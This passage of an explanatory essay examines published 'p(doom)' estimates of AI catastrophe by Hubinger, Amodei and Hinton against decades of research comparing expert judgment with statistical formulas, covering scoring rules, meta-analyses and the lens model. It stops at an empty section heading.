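# Explicit probability estimates and expert intuition in judging the risk of AI catastrophe

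## What counts as an explicit estimate and what counts as intuition

An explicit estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe is a number, usually a percentage, for the chance that AI will kill or disempower a large part of humanity. People who work in AI call this number "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can count past cases, and most published numbers come from experts who weighed the evidence in their heads. Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared such judgments with predictions made by formula, and the formulas have usually done as well or better. Whether those results support a percentage for AI catastrophe depends on how someone arrived at it.

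The first of three public examples comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) at the AI company Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. On the chance that AI kills all humans, he wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He did not explain how it would happen, and GDN Online reported that he called the risk from existing models "low". The technology site tbreak found no Anthropic technical forecast with the same probability in the material it reviewed.

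Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune (2023) that he guessed things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong. Two years later, when an interviewer asked for his p(doom), he said he hated the term but gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). Neither outlet reported a calculation behind either estimate or a reason for the increase.

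Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, is the most candid of the three about method. When the BBC asked him about Hubinger's 10% figure the day after the post, he said it seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", "but nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) has the fullest English wording. He added that a figure of 1% would be silly, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). In a 2024 video, Hinton had said that his own estimate was above 50%. He lowered it to his usual range of 10 to 20% because people he knew thought the risk smaller, but he gave no rule for how far to lower it.

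All three men stated a number that they seem to have reached by holistic judgment, which means combining evidence in one's head without a stated rule. (The older literature calls this clinical judgment because the first studies dealt with clinicians.) Any of them may have done calculations in private, but nobody else can repeat those calculations unless they are published.

### Numbers or words, rule or head

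Public arguments about p(doom) tend to merge two questions. The first is whether to express a risk as a number or in words. The second is whether to combine the evidence in one's head or by a fixed rule, which gives the same answer no matter who applies it. Prediction by a fixed rule is called mechanical, statistical or actuarial prediction.

An estimate can be stated in words or as a number, and either can come from judgment or from a fixed rule. A loan officer who reads an applicant's file and says "risky" has used judgment and words. If the same officer says "10%" after the same reading, only the language has changed. A checklist that labels anyone with three or more warning signs "high risk" is mechanical, although its output is a word. A bank that puts income and debts through an equation and gets 10% has used a rule and produced a number. When the psychologist Paul Meehl compared methods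 of prediction in 1954, he compared rules with human judgment, so his results provide little evidence about whether an expert who says "70%" does better than one who says "probably".

The case for numbers is mostly about accountability. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) recounts how Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, noticed that many expert forecasts are too vague to check. His remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, made a vague forecast of this kind in the September exchange when he wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years". Someone could write that sentence whether they believed the chance was 1% or 60%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts the danger, calling doom "a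 lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which ranks the two risks without giving a probability for either.

Critics object that a percentage makes a judgment seem more authoritative than it is. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said Hinton's 10 to 20% was "not grounded on science". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's reply that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He added that you would not get on a bus if you were told it had a 10% chance of crashing. Huang's complaint is about the evidence and how Hinton combined it. If Hinton had said only "a serious risk", his claim would have had the same grounding and been harder to check.

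Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". This seems to describe Hubinger's figure accurately, and Hinton more or less agrees. Scribner notes that Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who gives such probabilities is offering "their gut feeling". Shendruk also calls the prediction meaningless, but that is a separate claim, because hunches can carry information. Researchers have measured whether they do on questions that resolve, but not on AI catastrophe.

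### Five kinds of estimate

Several methods fall between a pure hunch and a pure formula. The table orders them from least to most mechanical, using the example of a bank estimating the chance that a borrower will default. A cue is a piece of information used for the prediction, such as a missed payment.

| Kind of estimate | At the bank | What people still judge | For AI catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
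| Stated hunch | An officer reads the file and says 10% | Everything | Exists: Hubinger, Amodei, Hinton |
| Average of many hunches | Ten officers each give a figure; the bank takes the mean | Every figure, and who sits on the panel | Exists: surveys and forecasting panels |
| Chain of judged steps | 20% chance of losing the job × 50% chance of default after that = 10% | The steps and the probability of each | Exists: several published models |
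| Formula with chosen weights | One point for each of three warning signs | The cues, their weights and what a score means | None in general use |
| Formula fitted to past outcomes | An equation whose weights best match 10,000 earlier loans | Which cues to try and which loans to include | Impossible for extinction |

Averaging is a rule, but it operates on hunches. Shendruk objects that it turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". That is partly right. Suppose each person's error has two parts, one that everybody shares and one that is personal and independent of the others. Averaging 100 people cuts the typical size of the personal part to a tenth and leaves the shared part where it was. If AI researchers all lean the same way, because they read the same papers or because only worried people answer surveys, a larger panel will not help. The choice of average matters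 too. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put doom at 99.99%. Put his figure together with 10% for Hubinger and 25% for Amodei, and the mean is 45% while the median is 25%. (The three were not answering the same question, which is a further problem.)

Decomposition replaces one large judgment with a chain of smaller ones, one for each step. The arithmetic is sound only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened and the chain covers every route to the outcome. The bank's chain leaves out defaults by borrowers who keep their jobs. If 2% of these borrowers default, the missing route adds 0.8 × 2% = 1.6 percentage points, and the answer rises to 11.6%. The bank can look up how large the missing route is, but someone estimating the risk of AI catastrophe has to imagine how large any missing route might be.

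In a rule with chosen weights, a person decides which cues count and how much, and the rule then combines them. One could build such an index for AI from capability tests, security incidents and the state of safeguards. But the index would produce a score, and converting that score into a probability would require either a record of outcomes or another judgment.

Only the last kind takes its weights from past outcomes. No one can fit an equation to extinctions caused by AI, because there have been none, but smaller harms have been recorded. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, holds more than 1,600 incidents by Shendruk's count, although volunteers submit them and most were already public. A statistician could use such a record to forecast next year's incidents. To estimate the risk of extinction from it, the statistician would have to assume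 how much rarer harms become as their size increases far beyond the largest in the data.

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a recent project that Harford describes and in which Tetlock takes part, doesn't fit neatly into the table because its forecasters are AI models. A machine produces the percentages, but they are closer to hunches than the word "automatic" suggests, because no one has fitted them to past catastrophes and a reader cannot look up the weights as one could with a bank's equation.

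So for AI catastrophe, there are more than a few estimates of only the three least mechanical kinds, and the input probabilities in all three come from someone's judgment.

### Base rates and scores

A reference class is the group of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the one at hand, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that group. If 300 of 10,000 similar borrowers defaulted, the base rate is 3%. Shendruk contrasts p(doom) with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which rest on more than a century of aviation records. Hinton made a similar point to the BBC, saying that humans have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than they are. In other words, he sees no good reference class. Others propose one anyway. Some use past technologies that people feared, which suggests a low risk, and some use species that met a more capable competitor, which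 suggests a high one. A forecaster still has to use judgment to choose between them.

Where outcomes are known, one can check stated probabilities against them. A forecaster is well calibrated if the probabilities match how often the events happen, so about one in ten of the events given a 10% probability should occur. Checking this takes many forecasts, and a well-calibrated forecaster can still know little about individual cases. If about 3% of a bank's borrowers default, an officer who gives every borrower a 3% chance of default is well calibrated but hasn't distinguished good borrowers from bad ones.

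Scoring rules capture both qualities in one figure. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better, and forecasters average the score over many questions. Say someone gives an event 10%. If it does not happen, the score is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. If it does, the score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Answering 50% earns 0.25 either way. (Some authors add up the squared errors for "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles every value.)

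The logarithmic score uses only the probability the forecaster gave to what occurred. In the version where lower is better, it is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A 10% forecast scores −ln(0.9) = 0.105 if the event does not happen and −ln(0.1) = 2.30 if it does.

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
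| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The Brier score and the logarithmic score both reward honest forecasts. For example, if an event happens with frequency q, the expected Brier score of stating p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

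The Brier score and the logarithmic score treat rare events differently, which matters for catastrophes. If one of ten questions resolves yes, a forecaster who said 10% each time averages 0.090 on the Brier score, and one who said 1% each time averages 0.098, which is barely worse. On the logarithmic score, the averages are 0.33 and 0.47. The logarithmic score is therefore more useful for judging whether a forecaster can tell 1% from 10%.

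Neither score can do anything with "more than 10%", which covers 11% and 90% alike. And extinction would leave nobody to do the scoring.

### Extinction, global catastrophe and smaller harms

The percentages also refer to different events. Extinction means that every human dies. From here on, a global catastrophe means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's people, today more than 800 million. Where a source uses another threshold, the text gives it. Some forecasts also cover smaller harms. AIRO's, for instance, range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the deaths of 10% of the world's population.

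These events are nested, because human extinction would also be a global catastrophe, and any global catastrophe would kill more than a thousand people. A consistent forecaster must give extinction the lowest probability and a thousand deaths the highest. Loss of human control over AI does not fit into this sequence. People could lose control and survive, or someone could use AI to build a weapon that kills everyone while the AI remains under human control. Scribner points out that some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or loss of control.

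News reports often blur these differences. Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", without specifying a death toll or a date. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reported this as the chance of a "society-ending disaster". In April 2025, Hinton put the chance that AI takes control from humans at 10 to 20%, and called it a wild guess (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). By October 2026, Constantin was reporting the same range as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades.

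Nesting also shows which estimates conflict. Amodei's 25% is compatible with a 1% estimate for extinction, because he could hold it and still think extinction very unlikely. Hubinger puts extinction within a decade above 10%, so he must give at least as high a probability to AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050, which is a broader outcome with a later deadline. Harford reports that AIRO's AI forecasters put that outcome below 5%, so they and Hubinger disagree even though their estimates use different thresholds.

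Deadlines need the same care. Shendruk restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030". If Hubinger's minimum risk of 10% were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. On that assumption, the change in deadline more than doubles the minimum risk for those years.

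## Studies that set formulas against experts on the same cases

Researchers compare formulas with experts by asking both to predict the same outcome for the same people, then waiting to see what happens. In the early 1940s, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin did this with the first-term grades of 162 students who had entered the arts college of the University of Minnesota in autumn 1939. The formula used two cues, the student's rank in high school and their score on a college aptitude test. Its weights came from an earlier group of students, and a clerk did the arithmetic.

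The experts were five counsellors, four of whom had doctorates. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's list of the information they had. They knew both of the clerk's numbers and also had more aptitude and achievement tests, a personality inventory, a test of vocational interests, an interviewer's notes and an eight-page form filled in by the student. The counsellor who made the prediction then interviewed the student.

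Sarbin scored both sides by correlation, where 1 means that predictions and outcomes line up perfectly and 0 means that the predictions are no help. The counsellors scored 0.69 and the equation 0.70 for the 89 women, and 0.35 and 0.45 for the 73 men. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call the men's gap significant and put it at 8% of the variation in grades (0.45² − 0.35² = 0.08). But Meehl had written in 1954 that there was no significant difference, which looks like the better reading because a gap this size among 73 people could easily be chance. Sarbin showed that the interview and extra paperwork gave the counsellors no detectable advantage over a clerk with two numbers, but he didn't really show that the equation was better.

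The counsellors also gave their predictions as numbers, on an eight-point scale, so they were doing the same thing as someone who states a p(doom) after weighing the evidence in their head.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Meehl proposed ground rules for comparing experts with formulas, and Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, call two of them the most important. The expert and the formula should have exactly the same data, and the formula should get no credit for fitting chance patterns in the cases used to build it. An equation with enough cues can match almost any set of past results, so researchers test it on new cases, as Sarbin did, give every cue the same weight, or use a very large sample.

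Researchers have often broken the rule that the formula and the expert should have the same data, nearly always by giving the expert more. Grove and Meehl's review included no study in which the formula had more. A win for the formula is easy to interpret despite this imbalance, but when the expert wins, it is hard to know whether they combined the evidence better or just had more of it.

It is harder to compare a formula with experts when the experts can decline to answer. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He listed 21 factors, such as the type of offence and whether the man had held a job, and counted how many were in each man's favour. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the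 25 who had fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists also made predictions, but they could mark a case as doubtful, and Burgess did not record how often they did.

By Meehl's figures, two of the psychiatrists were correct for 85% and 80% of the men they expected to succeed, and Burgess's count was correct for 76%. Among men expected to fail, the psychiatrists were correct for 30% and 51%, and the count for 69%. Recht reports 86% and 51% for the count, so the exact margins are uncertain. An expert who skips the difficult cases will look better than a formula that has to judge every case. Grove and Meehl excluded such comparisons from their review unless they could treat "doubtful" as an answer halfway between yes and no.

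Dawes and colleagues use a later parole study to illustrate the usual result. In Pennsylvania, an interviewer met each prisoner eligible for parole, read the reports from prison staff and a case analyst, and rated the prisoner's prospects on four- or five-point scales. John Carroll and colleagues, who published the study in 1982, looked at 743 cases that the parole board had decided after interviews in 1977 and 1978. The board granted parole in 84.7% of the cases and went against the interviewer's recommendation only once.

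Within a year, about a quarter of the parolees had failed by the board's standards, for example by absconding or committing a crime. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted any of the outcomes, and the highest correlation was 0.06. A model with three cues (the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules) had a correlation of 0.22. Among parolees convicted of new offences, the interviewers' ratings of how violent each person might be had a correlation of 0.27 with the seriousness of the crime, while a history of heroin use alone had a correlation of 0.45.

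The prisoners who worried the interviewers most stayed in prison, so no one could observe how they would have done on parole, and this lowers the interviewers' correlation. Only about 15% were refused parole, though, so this probably accounts for little of the gap between the interviewers and the formula. The formula was also a weak predictor, since a correlation of 0.22 explains only about 5% of the variation in outcomes.

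### Meehl's review in 1954

Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies of this kind, depending on how strictly he defined them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. The exception's statistics turned out to be inflated, and Grove and Meehl later counted it as a tie.

Meehl's conclusion was more cautious than his reputation suggests. He thought Sarbin's strong general claim for formulas was premature. Nearly all the studies tested predictions of success in education or training, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. Some of the equations had been fitted to the same cases they were tested on, and Meehl often knew little about how skilled the clinicians were.

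The margins also varied a great deal. One of the widest comes from a 1941 study by Wittman of 343 people who had electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. Wittman scored each patient on 30 items, some of them impressionistic, such as whether the patient's character was "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic", and weighted the items by judging how much each had mattered in earlier research. Grove and Meehl give hit rates for five levels of recovery. Their average, weighted by the number of patients at each level, is about 81% for the scale and 45% for the psychiatrists. The hospital's staff also judged how well the treatment had worked, which if anything should have made the psychiatrists' predictions look more accurate.

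Wittman's scale was a formula with chosen weights, like an index someone could build for AI risk, but Wittman could check the scale against 343 outcomes.

In 1936, Henry Chauncey compared an equation with three members of the freshman dean's office at Harvard in predicting the grades of 100 students. All four sets of predictions had correlations with the actual grades in the 0.60s. One staff member did better than the equation, which came second, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

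That result raises the possibility that the best experts beat formulas even if the average expert doesn't. Meehl took this seriously and wanted studies that followed the same experts over time, to separate skill from luck. His book includes a study by Melton that gives a partial answer, comparing 14 counsellors with an equation that used two predictors to forecast the grades of 543 new students. Eleven counsellors were less accurate than the equation, and the other three were more accurate, but not significantly. Melton also let counsellors see the equation's predictions before making their own. Their changes tended to make the predictions less accurate, although this result was only borderline significant.

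Dawes and colleagues describe a later experiment with the same outcome. Researchers asked people which of two baseball players had won an annual award, and told them that picking the player whose team finished higher was right 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who didn't, apparently because they ignored this rule more often. Both groups would have done better by always following it. Dawes and colleagues caution that researchers have tested this combination of formula and judgment in only a few settings.

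### The 136 studies

William Grove and four colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies), *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, in 2000. They found 136 studies in English, going back to the 1920s, that compared formulas with experts at predicting health or human behaviour. The topics ranged from medical diagnosis to success in job training, and the experts ranged from people with no experience of the task to highly trained medical specialists.

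The formula did notably better in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the expert did notably better in eight. (In their 1996 preview of the work, Grove and Meehl put these counts at 64, 64 and eight.) Many studies contained several comparisons, 617 in all, so the researchers used the median difference in each study as its result.

"Notably" means a difference of at least 0.1 on a scale that needs some explaining. The studies reported accuracy in different ways, and Grove and colleagues had to convert the figures before they could compare them. For hit rates, their examples match this formula, with angles in radians:

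effect = arcsin √(formula's hit rate) − arcsin √(expert's hit rate)

If an expert is right 60% of the time, an effect of 0.1 in the formula's favour means that the formula is right about 69.5% of the time. Starting from 50%, the same effect gives 60%. Starting from 90%, it gives about 95%, which is a smaller gain in percentage points but halves the errors. For correlations, Grove and Meehl give the example of 0.50 for the expert and 0.57 for the formula. (Recht describes the threshold as five percentage points, but in the middle of the range it is about ten.)

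The median effect across all 136 studies was about 0.09, just below the threshold. In a typical study, a formula would have had a hit rate of nearly 69% if the expert's was 60%. That is a useful improvement, but much smaller than the one in Wittman's study.

Formulas rarely lost to experts, but almost half the studies were ties, so the common summary "formulas beat experts" overstates the result. Experts won only eight of the 71 studies that had a winner, which is too few to be luck. If experts and formulas had been equally likely to win each of those studies, the chance of experts winning eight or fewer would be far below one in a billion.

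Grove and Meehl argue that studies in which the formula and the experts tie should count in favor of the formula, because it usually costs less. This makes sense for a hospital that assesses thousands of patients a year. Cost is a much weaker reason to prefer a formula for a single question about the future of humanity.

Grove and colleagues also looked for conditions that changed the result. Training and experience made no significant difference to how the experts compared with the formula. Experts fell further behind the formula when they had access to an interview, which counts against the idea that meeting a person reveals what the file leaves out. Experts did better than the formula in eight studies, and in seven of those they had more data than it did. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where experts did reliably better, but the eight studies had no subject or profession in common.

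Expert knowledge still matters because formulas often depend on it. Burgess chose his 21 factors from expert opinion about what helped or hurt a parolee. In Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, which Dawes and colleagues summarise, pathologists rated biopsies on nine features and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but a formula combining the nine feature ratings modestly predicted survival. The pathologists had noticed useful information in the biopsies but combined it poorly.

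### Reviews since 2000

Two later meta-analyses made the same comparison for narrower groups of experts. For *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006) found 67 studies of mental health practitioners from 56 years of research. In the most rigorous set, which gave 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. If this is a relative gain, it would raise a hit rate of 60% to about 68%, close to Grove's median. Recht reports that 52% of the 48 comparisons favoured the statistical method, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the clinicians. The size of the advantage varied with what was being predicted and how much information each side had. Much of this research was also available to Grove and colleagues, so the agreement between the two reviews is weaker confirmation than it would be if they drew on separate studies.

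Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, looked at hiring and university admissions. They had 25 samples from 17 studies, and chose comparisons in which the experts and the formula had data as similar as possible. These are the average correlations between prediction and outcome:

| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
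| --- | --- | --- |
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula's correlation with job performance is more than 50% higher than the experts', even though the experts knew the jobs and the organisations. The results are less secure for some of the other outcomes. An equation usually does a little worse on new people than on the people used to fit it, and when Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though it never reversed. The experts' figure in the last row is based on only 161 students, and the row includes a study of 38 people in which faculty ratings beat the formula by 0.74 to 0.54.

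The most serious challenge to the older evidence came from research on violence. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, examined nine earlier reviews that had all concluded that structured assessments predict crime better than unaided judgment. None of the reviews had directly compared the two. Of the 46 underlying studies of judgment, 89% had serious flaws and about two-thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier. Many had used a decision, such as whether to release a prisoner, in place of an actual prediction, although people make such decisions for many reasons besides risk.

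Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) then did the missing review, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, and registered their plan in advance. They included only studies that had tested tools and judgment directly against each other, and found 31, with 45,673 judgments of risk. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better, even after the researchers allowed for flaws in the studies. This much better test supports the old conclusion, at least for crime.

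Some assessors of violence risk use an approach called structured professional judgment. They rate each item on a fixed list of research-backed risk factors, then make an overall judgment without a formula. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* describes several large reviews in which this approach predicted violence about as well as purely mechanical tools. One, by Singh, Grann and Fazel in 2011, covered 68 studies and 25,980 people. It compared results from different groups of people, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison on the same cases. Singh and colleagues also found in 2013 that reported accuracy was about twice as high in studies that involved a tool's designers as in independent studies.

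If the result holds, much of the formula's advantage may come from making people look at the right cues every time, and less from the arithmetic. This would be good news for expert estimates of AI risk, since experts can write a checklist without any past catastrophes. But researchers chose the items on the violence checklists because those items had predicted violence in earlier groups of people, and no one can choose items for AI extinction that way.

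Feedback may also affect how well people do against formulas. In 2018, Dressel and Farid found that amateurs recruited online, given short descriptions of real defendants, predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool. But the amateurs learned after each of 50 predictions whether they were right, which working clinicians hardly ever do. Viljoen and colleagues report that when Lin and colleagues repeated the exercise without feedback in 2020, the tools did significantly better than the people. Experts on AI extinction are closer to the second situation, since they have never learned the outcome of such a forecast.

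### Where the comparisons apply

Grove and colleagues included only predictions of health and human behaviour, so their 136 studies provide no direct evidence about forecasts of, say, the weather or new technology. An AI catastrophe would depend on human decisions but also on how machines that don't yet exist behave.

The studies that compared formulas with experts covered recurring events, such as students' grades and parolees' returns to prison. The researchers could therefore score many predictions, and in most cases someone had already seen enough similar outcomes to know which cues were worth including. According to Recht, Meehl's result applies only when there are few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, the scoring is an average over many cases, and the future resembles the past. The question "Will AI kill everyone by 2036?" meets the first condition, because the answer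 is yes or no, and could perhaps meet the second. But there is only one case to average over, and people who argue about p(doom) disagree about whether the past is a guide.

Grove and colleagues recommended formulas over judgment only where an appropriate formula exists. Kuncel and colleagues argue that employers with few past cases can still make one by taking the weights from published research or from the pooled opinion of several experts. They also reject the idea that experts adapt better when a job changes, and say that nobody has shown this. Their argument works well for hiring, where decades of research on other employers' staff show roughly how much an ability test should count. For AI catastrophe, there is no closely related set of outcomes from which to take the weights, and expert opinion about the weights would be untested.

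When new cases are completely different from past experience, expert judgment has no automatic advantage over a formula. Recht points out that "both the clinician and the actuary are stuck" in that situation. An expert's sense of what is likely also comes from past cases, even if they can't say which ones. Hinton's point that humans have never created beings smarter than themselves therefore counts against his own estimate of 10 to 20% as much as against an equation.

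## Why simple formulas usually match or beat experts

In Einhorn's biopsy study, pathologists noticed features that predicted survival but combined them so poorly that their overall ratings predicted almost nothing. Psychologists measure this loss with the lens model, which grew out of Egon Brunswik's work. Someone judging something they can't observe, such as how a student will do next year, sees it only through cues, as if through a lens. In 1964 researchers turned this idea into an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into parts.

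### The lens model

A researcher needs a set of cases with the cues, the judge's predictions and the outcomes. They find the weighted sum of the cues that best matches the outcomes, which is the fitted formula. Bishop and Trout, two philosophers, give the example of a formula that predicts the price of mature red Bordeaux from the age of the vintage and the region's weather. The researcher then finds the weighted sum that best matches the judge's predictions, which is the model of the judge. The judge's accuracy is:

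r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Every symbol is a correlation:

| Symbol | Correlation between | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r | The judge's predictions and the outcomes | The judge's accuracy |
| Re | The fitted formula and the outcomes | How predictable the outcome is from a weighted sum of these cues |
| G | The fitted formula and the model of the judge | How well the judge's weights match the best weights |
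| Rs | The model of the judge and the judge's predictions | How consistently the judge applies those weights |
| C | The errors of the fitted formula and the errors of the model of the judge | What the judge adds beyond a weighted sum |

If G = 0.9, Re = 0.8, Rs = 0.7 and C = 0, the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. The model of the judge uses the same weights but applies them identically every time, so Rs drops out and its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The fitted formula's accuracy is 0.80. Of the judge's 0.30 shortfall against the formula, 0.22 comes from inconsistency and 0.08 from using the wrong weights.

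A judge can make up for inconsistency by knowing something the weighted sum misses, such as an informative combination of cues or a fact the researcher left out. Such knowledge produces a positive C. In the example, C would have to be about 0.50 for the judge to match the model, and researchers rarely find values that high.

A judge's Rs can fall below 1 because the judge is careless, or because the judge consistently applies a rule that no weighted sum can reproduce exactly, such as one with a sharp threshold.

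Chance limits how well any formula or expert can predict. The psychologist Robyn Dawes and colleagues give the example of a parolee whose future depends on which old friends he happens to meet in his first few days out of prison. Neither an interviewer nor a formula can predict that. A formula's low accuracy therefore doesn't show that a better judge exists, though people often take it that way. A dean once dismissed an admissions formula with a correlation of 0.4, against 0.2 for the committee, by saying that twice nothing is nothing. Dawes replied that the dean was assuming the rest of the variation could be predicted.

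### Replacing judges with copies of themselves

The worked example implies, oddly, that an expert could do worse than a formula built only from that expert's own opinions. Goldberg tested this in *Man versus Model of Man* (1970). He had in mind people like a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre, who only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. With so few known outcomes, no one there can fit a formula to them, but someone could fit one to the psychologist's ratings, and its predictions would not be affected by fatigue or boredom.

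Goldberg tested the method on 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics whom clinicians had already diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how psychotic each patient seemed, using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a model to each psychologist's ratings without using the diagnoses, then compared the model's predictions and the psychologist's ratings with the diagnoses.

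The models were more accurate than the psychologists they modeled in 86% of cases. When Goldberg built each model from a seventh of the patients and tested it on the rest, the models were still more accurate 79% of the time. But the gains were small. The average correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.31, while a formula fitted to the diagnoses reached 0.46.

Goldberg's figures for the average psychologist (G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77, C = 0.08) show why. The first part of the lens equation comes to 0.24, and the second adds about 0.05. Replacing the psychologist's judgments with a consistent weighted sum sets Rs to 1, which raises the first part to 0.31 but loses the 0.05. The psychologists did see something in the profiles that the weighted sum missed, but it added slightly less to their accuracy than their inconsistency took away.

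The psychologists' accuracy also varied widely, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.39. Goldberg averaged all 29 ratings for each patient, and this composite scored 0.35, better than the typical model. A model of the composite did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency (Rs rose to 0.89) and the model could remove little more. This is a reason to ask a panel about AI risk instead of one person, although neither a panel average nor a model corrects a mistake that all the experts share.

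Other researchers got similar results. Wiggins and Kohen asked 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois to predict other students' grades, and the model of each student's judgments predicted the grades better than the student did. The one published exception that Dawes knew of in 1979 was a study by Libby, in which 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and their models 72%. Goldberg later rescaled some of the financial ratios, which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the models were then more accurate than the officers they modeled. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

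Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled lens model results from 259 tasks in 78 papers. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) On average, judges had a correlation of 0.55 with the outcomes and models of the judges had 0.64. The average hides a large difference between novices and experts:

| Judges | Tasks | r | G | Re | Rs | C | Gain from using the model |
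| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | 200 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Some training | 29 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Replacing an expert with a model of that expert improved accuracy by almost nothing, because the experts were fairly consistent and added more beyond the weighted sum than novices did. Dawes and colleagues had written that only the weighted-sum part of people's judgment tracks outcomes, but a C of 0.17 suggests this was too strong. The experts and novices faced different tasks, so the table doesn't show that expertise makes people less accurate. Once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for how predictable the tasks were, the two groups were about equally accurate.

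The experts' main weakness was how they weighted the information. With a G of 0.68, a perfectly consistent copy of the average expert would score about 0.50, while a fitted formula could score up to 0.74. The copy can't close that gap because it keeps the expert's weights. Fitting better weights requires data on outcomes.

These averages may be somewhat off. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, which covers 31 studies, argues that earlier reviews may have misestimated how much results vary because they didn't correct for problems such as measurement error.

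Someone could apply Goldberg's method to AI catastrophe, because it doesn't require data on past catastrophes. An expert would give a probability for each of, say, 100 invented scenarios that differ in factors such as how capable the AI is and how well its developers can monitor it. A model fitted to those answers would show how much weight the expert gives each factor and would apply those weights consistently. At present nobody can tell whether the rise in Amodei's estimate reflected new evidence or day-to-day variation in his judgment. But the results for experts suggest that the model's estimates would be only slightly better than the expert's own, and nobody could check them.

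### Equal and random weights

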